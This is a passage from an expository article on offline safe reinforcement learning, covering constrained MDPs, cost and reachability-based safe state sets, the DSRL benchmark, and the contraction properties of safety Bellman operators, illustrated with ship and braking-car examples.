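# Safe state sets under cost constraints in offline safe reinforcement learning

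## Constrained decisions learned from a fixed dataset

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains a decision-making program, the agent, to do a task well while keeping some measure of harm under a limit. The harm may be collisions, speeding or entry into a forbidden zone. Whether the agent can keep to the limit depends on its current situation. For example, a car ten metres from a wall can avoid a collision only if it is moving slowly enough to stop in time. The agent's safe state set consists of the situations from which it can still keep to the limit. In offline safe reinforcement learning, the agent has to work out this set from a fixed record of past behaviour, without testing any actions itself.

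Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, give ships in the Singapore Strait as an example. Vessels there steer through narrow lanes between anchorages and land, and the risk of collision is too high to let a program learn by trial and error. But ships already broadcast their position, speed and heading, so there are many records to learn from.

### The constrained Markov decision process

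The usual mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. At each step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$. It receives a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, incurs a cost $c(s_t,a_t)\ge 0$, and moves to a next state drawn from the transition probabilities $T(s'\mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each action in each state.

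A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks amounts that arrive later. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-length overview, also interprets $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step.

The agent's problem is then

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[c_0+\gamma c_1+\gamma^2 c_2+\cdots\big]\le\delta .$$

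Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and $\delta$ is the budget. A sensible budget lies between zero and $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $c_{\max}$ is the highest cost of a single step, because no policy's total discounted cost can exceed that limit. If $c_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the limit is 100. Many experiments add up the costs without discounting over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish.

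Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) write in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that cost determines which policies are admissible and reward ranks those policies. A small error about reward therefore makes the agent slightly worse at its task, but a small error about cost near the limit can make it unsafe.

### Values and the Bellman equation

Most methods work through value functions. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ can expect from state $s$ onward, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the first action is $a$ and $\pi$ chooses every action after it. A star marks the best policy. The best values satisfy the Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state to the values of the states that follow it:

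$$V^*(s)=\max_a Q^*(s,a),\qquad Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^*(s')\big].$$

Suppose a ship is at the entrance to a strait and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$. The only reward is 10 for entering the harbour, which ends the voyage. A waypoint just outside the harbour is one step away from it, so the waypoint has value 10. From the entrance, the ship can reach the waypoint in one step by crossing a busy traffic lane, which is worth $0.9\times10=9$, or in two steps by taking a detour, which is worth $0.9\times0.9\times10=8.1$. The Bellman equation takes the maximum, so the entrance has value 9.

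That figure was calculated without simulating a whole voyage, since each value came from the one a step later. Learning algorithms do the same with estimates, moving $Q(s,a)$ towards $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. Using one estimate in the training target for another is called bootstrapping, and it can spread errors from the estimates for later states to those for earlier states.

The cost value $V_C^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of future costs from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q_C^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the first action is $a$. If crossing the lane has a cost of 3 and every other action has a cost of 0, the cost value at the entrance is 3 for crossing and 0 for the detour.

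### Learning without acting

In the offline setting, the agent has only a dataset of recorded transitions $(s,a,r,c,s')$. The policy or mixture of policies that produced them is called the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$, which is usually unknown. For example, a dataset of ship tracks combines the behaviour of thousands of crews.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the field, describes the task as answering "what if" questions about what would have happened had somebody acted differently. Every Bellman update involves such a question, because its target contains a maximum over all actions in the next state, and the behaviour policy may never have taken most of them there. A neural network still outputs a value for each of these out-of-distribution actions, but training compares its output with a target only at recorded pairs of state and action. Errors elsewhere are therefore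 never directly minimised, as *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) points out. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls this problem extrapolation error and states that an estimate can be arbitrarily bad without enough similar data nearby.

Random errors might be tolerable if they averaged out, but the maximum selects the action with the largest overestimate. For costs, the agent minimises instead, which reverses the bias. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes this case, in which values of unseen actions come out systematically too low. Suppose that every action in some state leads to a future cost of 5, and that the network's errors at the unseen actions range from −4 to +4. The minimum over many such actions will be close to 1. With a budget of 2, the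 state looks safe even though every action exceeds the budget, and bootstrapping passes the underestimate back to the states before it.

An agent that could act would soon correct a mistaken cost estimate by trying the attractive action and incurring its cost. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) stresses that offline learning lacks this self-correction. The common precaution is to keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy by capping some measure of the distance between them. If the cap is too tight, the agent can do little better than the people or programs that made the recordings. Other remedies raise the cost estimates for unrecorded actions or never use estimates for those actions.

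### What one limit on the average episode permits

Even with perfect values, the CMDP constraint limits only the expected cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still go over budget on most voyages. In the ship example, crossing costs 3. If the budget is 2, a policy that crosses with probability 2/3 has an expected cost of exactly 2, so it is admissible, although it goes over budget on two voyages out of three. It is also better than always taking the detour, with an expected reward of 8.7 against 8.1.

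Cost is also averaged across starting states. If half of all voyages start in open water and cost nothing, the other half can cost 4 each and the average will be 2. The average also doesn't distinguish between costs that a better policy could have avoided and costs that every policy would incur from those starting states.

Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) make this objection in *Feasible Actor-Critic* with the example of a braking car. If the car can slow down by at most 5 m/s², it needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s and 40 metres from 20 m/s. The stopping distance at each speed marks the boundary between states where the car can still avoid a crash and states where it can't. A policy trained under a limit on average cost did not reproduce this boundary well.

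A policy can meet a safety limit on average and still exceed it in many episodes. Ma and colleagues measured this in Car-Goal, a simulated navigation task in which a car collects bonuses among obstacles, with dangerous actions limited to 10% of steps. PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used method that constrains the average, finished training with a rate of 9.8%, but its final policy exceeded 10% in 47 of 100 test episodes. Their own method, which imposes the limit separately for each starting state from which some policy can meet it, had 8 such episodes but also a lower return, 7.5 against 11.0. All these agents learned online, by acting in the simulator, so missing data cannot explain the gap.

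Other papers also distinguish a limit on average cost from constraints on individual states or steps. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, call the limit on the average a soft constraint, because any positive budget leaves some chance of a violation. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) replaces it with a bound on the expected cost of every step, which a CMDP does not guarantee. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, start from the observation that a cap on expected cumulative cost does not explicitly address violations at individual states.

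### Why learning everything together is unstable

The usual way to enforce the average limit is a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\lambda\ge0$ that acts as a price on cost. The constrained problem becomes

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[V_R^\pi(s)-\lambda\,(V_C^\pi(s)-\delta)\big],$$

where $V_R^\pi$ is the reward value. Offline versions add the cap on the distance from $\pi_\beta$. Training alternates. The policy improves at the current price, then the price rises if the policy spends more than $\delta$ and falls if it spends less.

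In the ship example, the policy swings between overspending and excessive caution. At price $\lambda$, crossing is worth $9-3\lambda$ and the detour 8.1, so the two are equal at $\lambda=0.3$. Below that price the ship always crosses and spends 3, so the price rises. Above it the ship always takes the detour and spends nothing, so the price falls. The mixture that spends exactly 2 is optimal only at $\lambda=0.3$, where every other mixture has the same value.

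Real training runs are messier than this, but they also oscillate, and much work goes into damping the oscillations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats the multiplier as a controller in a feedback loop. The classic update and the popular PID variant, which also responds to the current size and trend of the violation, are both special cases of this scheme. Even with better control, a single multiplier doesn't tell the agent which states are dangerous.

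Ma and colleagues used a neural network to output a separate multiplier for each state. The multiplier grows without bound in states where no policy can meet the cost limit, so a very large value also serves as a warning. But they also report oscillation and sensitivity to how the network is updated. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using a network makes the oscillation worse, partly because the network generalises, so a high multiplier at a hazard also raises the multipliers of safe states nearby.

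The oscillation comes from a circular dependence. The reward and cost values both depend on the current policy, the policy is chosen using both values, and the multiplier responds to the cost value and changes the policy's objective. Zheng and colleagues observe that minor approximation errors can bootstrap across all of these and cause severe instability. The problem is worse offline because, when the cost value of an unrecorded action is underestimated, the policy moves towards that action and no new experience is available to correct it.

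Brahmanage and Kumar compute the safe set before learning from the reward. They start from $V_C^*$, the lowest cost value that any policy attains, which depends on the costs and transitions but not on the reward or the policy being trained. A state belongs to the safe set if $V_C^*$ at that state is within the remaining budget. Reward learning can then be limited to actions that keep the agent in the set, without tuning a penalty weight on cost.

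The estimation problem remains because $V_C^*$ contains a minimum over actions, so bias at unrecorded actions directly affects the safe set. In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) explain that a small bias in the values rarely matters much in ordinary offline learning. It matters more when a policy has to stay under a limit, because cost values that are too low make the policy unsafe and values that are too high make it too conservative.

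### The DSRL benchmark

Liu and colleagues also supplied the field's common testing ground, DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning). It has 38 simulated tasks in three families.

| Family | Tasks | Recorded episodes | Budgets tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 21 | 51,709 | 20, 40, 80 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | 14,498 | 10, 20, 40 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 9,000 | 10, 20, 40 |

In 16 of the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, a simple point robot or car has to reach a goal, press a button, push a box or drive in a circle while avoiding hazards or staying within boundaries. In the other five, robots such as a walker or a swimmer must move fast without breaking a speed limit. In the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, which have shorter episodes, a ball, car, drone or four-legged "ant" runs along a track or circles inside a boundary. MetaDrive is a driving simulator with three levels of road difficulty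 and three traffic densities. Its cost function covers collisions, leaving the road and speeding.

To collect the data, Liu and colleagues trained several safe reinforcement learning algorithms under many different cost limits, pooled the episodes, and removed near-duplicates with similar total reward and cost. The behaviour policy is a deliberately varied mixture that produces both safe and unsafe episodes, so the data are probably easier to learn from than the logs of one cautious operator. Liu and colleagues also provide filters that make the data harder to learn from by thinning them, removing ranges of reward and cost, or relabelling some dangerous episodes as low-cost and high-reward.

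The tasks also differ considerably in how much the budget restricts them. *GAS* (2026), a paper on a later method, reports that the highest cost of any recorded episode is 200, over 500 steps, in the ant's circle task and 40 in the car's run task. The loosest budget, 40, therefore allows every recorded episode of the car's run task, while a budget of 10 excludes most of the range of costs recorded in the ant's task.

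Two scores summarise a trained policy. Normalised reward places its average episode reward $R_\pi$ between the lowest and highest rewards recorded for the task,

$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R_\pi-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}},$$

sometimes multiplied by 100. Normalised cost divides its average episode cost $C_\pi$ by the budget,

$$C_{\text{norm}}=\frac{C_\pi+\epsilon}{\delta+\epsilon},$$

with a small positive $\epsilon$ so that the ratio exists when the budget is zero. A value above 1 means that the policy breaks the limit, and the benchmark then counts it as unsafe whatever its reward.

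The published scores are averages over three budgets, three random seeds and 20 test episodes. A policy with average costs of 14, 16 and 16 under budgets of 10, 20 and 40 has normalised costs of 1.4, 0.8 and 0.4. Their mean is 0.87, so the policy passes even though it exceeded the strictest budget by 40%. Because of the averaging, a passing score also does not show how many individual episodes went over budget.

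## Which states count as safe

The DSRL scores describe whole policies, whereas the safe state set is defined by whether each individual state is safe. Some papers measure future cost as a running total and others as the highest cost at any one step. Random events complicate both measures.

### The budgeted safe set

Brahmanage and Kumar take the lowest cost value $V_C^*$, introduced earlier, and its counterpart for a state and an action,

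$$V_C^*(s)=\min_\pi V_C^\pi(s),\qquad Q_C^*(s,a)=\min_\pi Q_C^\pi(s,a),$$

and compare them with a budget $\delta$:

$$S(\delta)=\{s: V_C^*(s)\le\delta\},\qquad A(s,\delta)=\{a: Q_C^*(s,a)\le\delta\}.$$

$S(\delta)$ is the set of safe states for budget $\delta$, and $A(s,\delta)$ is the set of safe actions in state $s$. An action is safe if the agent can take it and still stay within the budget by being as cautious as possible afterwards. The agent has to check again at the next state, using its remaining budget, because the definition doesn't require it to be cautious after the first action.

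A state is safe exactly when it has at least one safe action. The lowest cost from a state is the minimum over first actions, so $V_C^*(s)=\min_a Q_C^*(s,a)$. Let $a^*$ be an action that attains this minimum. If $s$ is in $S(\delta)$, then $Q_C^*(s,a^*)=V_C^*(s)\le\delta$, so $a^*$ is in $A(s,\delta)$. Conversely, if any action has $Q_C^*(s,a)\le\delta$, then $V_C^*(s)\le\delta$, so $s$ is in $S(\delta)$. This argument is valid if the minimum exists, which it always does when there are finitely many actions.

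Both sets grow with the budget. If $\delta\le\delta'$, every state with $V_C^*(s)\le\delta$ also has $V_C^*(s)\le\delta'$, so $S(\delta)\subseteq S(\delta')$, and the same reasoning gives $A(s,\delta)\subseteq A(s,\delta')$. The values don't depend on $\delta$, so an agent can learn them once and use them to find the safe set for any budget. $S(\delta)$ contains every state when $\delta\ge c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

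Brahmanage and Kumar also extend the definitions to several kinds of cost, each with its own budget, by keeping only the states and actions that pass the test for every cost separately. Under this extension, a safe state is no longer guaranteed to have a safe action. Suppose a ship can either cross a traffic lane, with a collision cost of 1 and no fuel cost, or take a detour, with a fuel cost of 1 and no collision cost. If both budgets are zero, the ship's state passes both tests, because the detour avoids the collision cost and crossing avoids the fuel cost. But neither action avoids both costs, so the combined set of safe actions is empty.

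### One policy's set and the largest set

Each policy $\pi$ has its own safe set, $\{s: V_C^\pi(s)\le\delta\}$. This set is a subset of $S(\delta)$ because $V_C^*(s)\le V_C^\pi(s)$ for every state $s$. $S(\delta)$ is the union of these sets over all policies, and so the largest of them.

At the entrance to the strait in the earlier example, crossing the lane costs 3 and the detour costs nothing, so the entrance belongs to $S(0)$. A crew that always crosses would incur the cost of 3, so at a budget of 2 the entrance is outside that crew's own set. If 90% of the recorded crews cross, the average future cost in the data is 2.7, and an agent that learned from these records by estimating the cost value of the behaviour policy would wrongly conclude that the entrance is unsafe at that budget.

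A policy that always takes the action with the lowest $Q_C^*$ attains the largest safe set for every budget, but it ignores the reward. In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) argue that the agent has to take the safest action only at the boundary of the set, and that elsewhere it can choose among safe actions by their reward.

An agent restricted to safe actions can still earn less reward than one that only has to limit its average cost. At a budget of 2, the only safe action at the entrance is the detour, because crossing has a cost value of 3. The restricted agent's expected reward is therefore slightly lower than that of the randomised policy that met the average limit. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that the two requirements are equivalent when the environment and the policy are deterministic. They acknowledge that their restriction may be stricter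 than the original constraint in random environments.

### States that can stay free of violations

Much of the research on safe control uses a constraint function $h(s)$ instead of a cost budget. The function is positive when state $s$ violates the constraint. For example, if ships must stay 500 metres apart, $h$ could be 500 minus the distance in metres to the nearest ship.

The condition $h(s)\le0$ only rules out a violation in the present state. The braking car described earlier has not hit anything when it is 30 metres from a wall at 20 m/s, but it can no longer stop in time. Yu and colleagues call a state "safe" if it has no present violation and "feasible" if some policy starting there can avoid violations for ever. Their "safe set" is therefore larger than the feasible set, because it includes states like the car's, where a later violation is unavoidable.

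*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 tutorial, makes a similar distinction with a stricter test. It calls a state endlessly feasible only if every policy that meets the constraint now leads to states where some policy can meet it again. One good policy is not enough, because the reward may lead the agent to choose another. For example, at a fork where one road leads to safety and the other to a dead end, some policy avoids every violation, but the fork fails the stricter test if the constraint doesn't cover enough future steps to exclude the dead end. Restricting the agent to safe actions solves this by removing the road to the dead end.

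To capture lasting safety in one number, Yu and colleagues take the worst violation along the whole future trajectory:

$$V_h^\pi(s)=\max_{t\ge0}h(s_t),\qquad V_h^*(s)=\min_\pi V_h^\pi(s),\qquad s_0=s.$$

If the worst value is at most zero, no violation ever occurs, so the zero-violation set is $Z=\{s:V_h^*(s)\le0\}$. Control theorists also call this set the viability kernel.

The violation value comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for verifying that physical systems are safe. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) describes the original form, in which a controller keeps $h$ as low as possible while a disturbance, such as wind, pushes it up. The safe set contains the states from which the controller can prevent $h$ from ever becoming positive, even under the worst disturbance. Engineers traditionally compute the violation value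 by solving a partial differential equation on a grid of states, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which limits the method to about six in practice. Reinforcement learning replaces the grid with a neural network, which scales much better but only approximates the true set. Yu and colleagues applied it to states with up to 112 variables. Planning for the worst disturbance can make the safe set excessively small, and many of the learned versions, including that of Yu and colleagues, assume no disturbance.

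Reachability constrained reinforcement learning, the method of Yu and colleagues, uses the zero-violation set to split the agent's task in two:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[V_R^\pi(s)\,\mathbf{1}_{s\in Z}-V_h^\pi(s)\,\mathbf{1}_{s\notin Z}\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_h^\pi(s)\le0\ \text{ for every starting state } s\in Z.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the expectation is over starting states. Inside $Z$, the agent maximises reward and must avoid every violation. Outside $Z$, where a violation is inevitable, it tries to minimise the worst one. Because $Z$ is not known in advance, Yu and colleagues learn the policy together with a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state, as Ma and colleagues do. Zheng and colleagues use the same split but estimate $Z$ from the dataset first, to avoid the instability of joint training.

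### The two definitions agree at a budget of zero

The zero-violation set is a special case of the budgeted set when the cost is the positive part of the violation, $c(s)=\max(h(s),0)$. In a deterministic environment, a policy produces one trajectory from each state, and its cost value is $c(s_0)+\gamma c(s_1)+\gamma^2c(s_2)+\cdots$. No term is negative, so the sum is zero exactly when $h(s_t)\le0$ at every step, which is equivalent to $V_h^\pi(s)\le0$. Some policy therefore has zero cost value at $s$ if and only if some policy has a violation value of at most zero there, so $Z=S(0)$. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) prove the corresponding statement for a single policy in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

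$V_C^*$ is never negative and is exactly zero throughout the set, so even a tiny positive estimation error excludes a safe state. $V_h^*$ can be well below zero inside the set, and if its true value is −0.5, an error of 0.1 does not change its sign. Zheng and colleagues make this argument for $V_h^*$. In a small navigation task among hazards, they had to relax the cost condition to $V_C^*(s)\le0.001$ to compare the two definitions. But the advantage depends on a function $h$ that measures how far the agent is from a violation. Ganai and colleagues use an $h$ that is never negative, which makes $V_h^*$ exactly zero throughout the set too.

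### An example with four states

Let $\gamma=0.9$, and suppose the agent has only one available action in each state. State F has cost 0, and the agent stays there. State E has cost 1 and leads to F. State D has cost 1, and the agent stays there. State X has cost 0 and leads to D. Let $h$ be 1 in states with cost 1 and −1 in states with cost 0.

| State | Cost now | Calculation | $V_C^*$ | $V_h^*$ |
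|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | $0+0.9\times0$ | 0 | −1 |
| E | 1 | $1+0.9\times0$ | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | $1/(1-0.9)$ | 10 | 1 |
| X | 0 | $0+0.9\times10$ | 9 | 1 |

The safe sets are $S(0)=\{F\}$, $S(1)=\{F,E\}$, $S(9)=\{F,E,X\}$ and $S(10)=\{F,E,D,X\}$. Only F and X have no present violation, so checking only for present violations would rank X above E, although X's cost is nine times E's.

The zero-violation set contains only F. It excludes E, X and D, and $V_h^*$ is 1 for all three, so a single violation of size 1 counts as much as an endless series of them. An agent choosing between E and D by $V_h^*$ alone would have no reason to prefer E.

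Ganai and colleagues object that, under the method of Yu and colleagues, an agent outside the zero-violation set minimises only its worst violation, so it may never return, even when it could, and may accumulate any number of smaller violations. Learning also suffers, because $V_h$ does not change when an improvement leaves the worst violation the same. Ganai and colleagues therefore minimise the cost value outside the set. For deterministic environments, they prove that the resulting policy returns to the set whenever some policy can, provided that $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. For example, if D had an exit that cost 20 once and led to F, an agent with $\gamma=0.9$ would stay in D, at a total discounted cost of 10. With $\gamma=0.96$, staying would cost 25 and the agent would leave. When they tested their own method with $V_h$ instead, it incurred very high costs.

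Discounting also weakens the guarantee from a positive budget. A state that leads to D after 22 steps without cost has a cost value of $10\times0.9^{22}\approx0.98$, so it belongs to $S(1)$ along with E, even though an agent starting there ends up in permanent violation. This cannot happen at a budget of zero, because a discounted cost is still positive however late it occurs.

### Random transitions

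When the next state is random, the total cost from a state varies from run to run, and "within the budget" can mean several things. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven common formulations. Three of them lead to different safe sets:

- Under the expected reading, the average cost from the state must be at most $\delta$. This is the definition of $S(\delta)$, since $V_C^*$ is an expectation.
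- Under the almost-sure reading, the cost must be at most $\delta$ with probability 1. At a budget of zero, this means that a violation has probability zero.
- Under the probabilistic reading, the chance of any violation must be at most some number $p$.

A fifth state, G, shows how they differ. G has zero cost and two actions. The steady action always leads to E, while the gamble leads to F with probability 0.9 and to D with probability 0.1. Both actions have a cost value of 0.9, calculated as $0.9\times1$ for the steady action and $0.9\times(0.1\times10)$ for the gamble.

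| Requirement at G | Steady action | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 0.9 | Met | Met |
| Cost at most 0.9 with probability 1 | Met | Broken: one run in ten costs 9 |
| Chance of any violation at most 0.1 | Broken: a violation is certain | Met |
| No violation, with probability 1 | Broken | Broken |

The two actions are equivalent under the expected-cost reading, but the other readings differ on which one is acceptable. A policy that satisfies an almost-sure budget also satisfies the same budget in expectation, but it may still incur some cost in every run. At a budget of zero, the expected and almost-sure readings coincide, because a non-negative cost averages zero only if it is zero with probability 1.

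*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example of how much damage a limit on expected damage permits. One action brings a reward of 1 and damage of 1, and the other stops both the reward and the damage. If total damage must never exceed 5, the best policy takes the damaging action five times and then stops. If only expected damage is limited to 5, the best policy takes the damaging action with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies have an expected reward of 5, but the randomised policy does more than 5 damage in about a third of episodes, since $(5/6)^6\approx0.33$, and at least 20 in about one episode in forty.

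The almost-sure reading has the opposite problem. If every action in a state carries even a slight risk of a violation, the state is outside the zero-violation set. Ganai and colleagues argue that this excludes a large part of the state space in many environments, and call the definition too conservative to be practical. They replace the yes-or-no question with a probability,

$$\phi^\pi(s)=\Pr\nolimits_\pi\big(h(s_t)>0\text{ for some }t\mid s_0=s\big),$$

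and write $\phi^*(s)$ for its value under a policy with the lowest expected cost. They don't choose a cut-off $p$. Instead, $\phi^*$ sets the balance between the agent's two objectives. If the safest policy has a 20% chance of a violation, the agent gives weight 0.8 to reward and 0.2 to avoiding cost, and the requirement of zero cost applies with probability 0.8.

However, $\phi^*$ is not always the lowest achievable probability of a violation. Suppose one action has a 50% chance of a violation with cost 1, and another has a 10% chance of a violation with cost 10. Their expected costs are 0.5 and 1, so the policy with the lowest expected cost takes the first action and $\phi^*=0.5$, although taking the second action would reduce the probability to 0.1.

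In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) require a robot to stay in an allowed region for a whole episode with at least a set probability. They used this framework to train policies for a humanoid and a small drone. They average the probability over starting states, so the constraint certifies a policy as a whole and doesn't identify individual states as safe. They also note that a limit on expected cost is not equivalent to the probabilistic limit, but can imply it if the cost is chosen suitably.

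Wachi and colleagues give the inequality behind one such choice:

$$\Pr(\text{at least one unsafe step})\le\mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

If each unsafe step costs 1, an expected undiscounted cost of at most 0.1 guarantees a violation probability of at most 0.1, because every run with a violation has at least one unsafe step. The bound can be very loose. If the gamble at G leads to 100 steps in D with probability 0.1, the expected number of unsafe steps is 10, which is too large to limit the probability. With discounting, the guarantee fails. At $\gamma=0.9$, a violation that is certain to happen after 22 steps has a discounted cost of only 0.098.

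### Hard and soft limits

The case for hard limits is strongest for events such as collisions. Yu and colleagues note that a vehicle has to keep a safe distance at every moment, because a collision can happen in one step and a low average cost doesn't undo it. Zheng and colleagues consider soft limits unacceptable in safety-critical industry, and they count even a per-step cost limit as soft if it is above zero. Both groups add that the right cost budget varies by task and takes engineering judgement to choose, whereas a limit of zero needs no tuning.

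Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) repeat the case for hard limits in *Safe Score Matching*. In a deterministic environment with exact values, an agent that starts in the zero-violation set and takes only actions with $Q_h^*(s,a)\le0$ never leaves the set. A trained agent has only estimates of those values, so it can still violate a hard limit in practice. Li and colleagues therefore measure its safety by experiment and claim no guarantee for it.

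Brahmanage and Kumar argue for budgets because many real constraints concern accumulated cost, which earlier reachability methods don't handle. Their data from the Singapore Strait illustrate why requiring zero cost is difficult. In congested test scenarios, the recorded captains had a 30% rate of close-quarters encounters, in which ships come within 555 metres of each other, so a complete ban would exclude much of the behaviour the agent is supposed to learn from. A budget gives a weaker guarantee than a ban, because in random environments their theorem bounds only the expected cost, and single voyages can exceed the budget.

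Expected cost is also popular because it is mathematically convenient, according to Wachi and colleagues. It has the same form as expected reward, so the standard algorithms apply to both. Setting the budget of such an algorithm to zero is a poor substitute for a hard constraint. When Ganai and colleagues did this with PPO-Lagrangian, the policy had few violations but earned almost no reward.

Some tasks need both hard and soft constraints. Ganai and colleagues simulated two drones that had to pass through a tunnel one at a time. The hard constraints were to avoid the walls, which took priority, and to stay more than 0.5 metres apart. The soft constraint was to stay within 0.8 metres of each other so they could communicate. The drones always avoided the walls and almost always kept their minimum separation. They broke the soft constraint in the middle of the flight, when one had to wait while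 the other went through.

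## Bellman equations for safety values

The cost value and the violation value are both defined over an infinite future, but an offline dataset contains only single steps. A safety Bellman equation relates these values to single steps by expressing the value at one state in terms of the value at the next. For the cost value, this equation has the same form as the one for reward. The violation value needs a different equation, which is unreliable for learning without a discount factor, but discounting changes which states count as safe.

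### A sum and a maximum

The lowest cost value satisfies

$$Q_C^*(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_C^*(s')\big],\qquad V_C^*(s)=\min_a Q_C^*(s,a).$$

For the violation value, suppose first that transitions are deterministic, so that action $a$ in state $s$ always leads to the same next state $s'_a$. The worst violation from $s$ onward is either the present one or the worst one from the next state onward, whichever is larger:

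$$V_h^*(s)=\max\Big\{h(s),\;\min_a V_h^*(s'_a)\Big\}.$$

In the earlier example with four states, X has no present violation but leads to D, so its violation value is $\max\{-1,1\}=1$.

Offline methods have to estimate both minima from recorded actions, but the properties of the equations are easier to see with exact minima.

### Why the maximum needs a discount

Algorithms solve a Bellman equation by repeated substitution. They start with a guess $V$, compute the right-hand side at every state, and use the result as the next guess. Let $\mathcal{T}V$ be the result of one such round. The procedure is reliable if $\mathcal{T}$ is a contraction, which means that some number $\beta<1$ satisfies

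$$\|\mathcal{T}V_1-\mathcal{T}V_2\|\le\beta\,\|V_1-V_2\|$$

for any two guesses, where $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest absolute difference at any state. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the equation has exactly one solution and that every round multiplies the largest error by at most $\beta$.

The operator for the sum is a contraction with $\beta=\gamma$. When it is applied to two value functions and one result is subtracted from the other, the costs cancel and the remaining difference is multiplied by $\gamma$. Taking averages or minima cannot increase the largest difference.

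The maximum has no such factor. State F has $h=-1$ and the agent stays there, so its equation is $V(F)=\max\{-1,V(F)\}$. Every number from −1 upward satisfies this equation, so a first guess of 5 stays at 5 in every round, although the true value is −1. With exact arithmetic, starting from $V=h$ avoids the problem, because the value after $k$ rounds is then the worst violation within $k$ steps. But a neural network makes new errors in every round, and further rounds never reduce an overestimate in a loop like F's.

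Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a discounted version:

$$\mathcal{B}V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\;\min_a V(s'_a)\Big\}.$$

We can again read the discount factor $\gamma$ as the probability that the run continues. With probability $1-\gamma$, the run ends immediately and the worst violation is the present one. Otherwise, the worst violation is the larger of the present one and the worst future one.

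To prove that $\mathcal{B}$ is a contraction, take two guesses $V_1$ and $V_2$ that differ by at most $d$ at any state.

1. The term $(1-\gamma)h(s)$ is the same for both guesses and cancels.
2. The two minima differ by at most $d$. If $a$ is the best action under $V_1$, then $\min_{a'}V_2(s'_{a'})\le V_2(s'_a)\le V_1(s'_a)+d$, so the second minimum exceeds the first by at most $d$. The same argument holds with the guesses exchanged.
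3. Taking the maximum with the same number $h(s)$ cannot widen the gap, because $|\max\{h,x\}-\max\{h,y\}|\le|x-y|$.

Multiplying by $\gamma$ gives $|\mathcal{B}V_1(s)-\mathcal{B}V_2(s)|\le\gamma d$ at every state, which completes the proof. State F's equation becomes $V(F)=-(1-\gamma)+\gamma\max\{-1,V(F)\}$, and −1 is its only solution.

In their survey, Ganai and colleagues list results from Fisac and colleagues for systems with up to 18 state variables, three times the practical limit of grid methods. They classify Fisac and colleagues' method as one for deterministic systems.

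At $\gamma=0.99$, the largest error halves about every 69 rounds. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, note that training is stable only if $\gamma$ is below 1, but the learned value is accurate only if $\gamma$ is close to 1. They also cite a standard bound on the effect of fitting errors. If each round adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, the value of the resulting policy can be wrong by up to $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, even if the policy always picks the best action according to the current estimate. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the bound is 198, so contraction guarantees very little for a neural network, even though it guarantees convergence when the updates are exact.

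### How the discount moves the boundary

The DSRL datasets record costs but not distances to a violation, so $h$ has to be constructed from the costs. Keswani and colleagues, following Zheng and colleagues, set $h=-1$ in states without cost and $h=M=25$ in states with cost.

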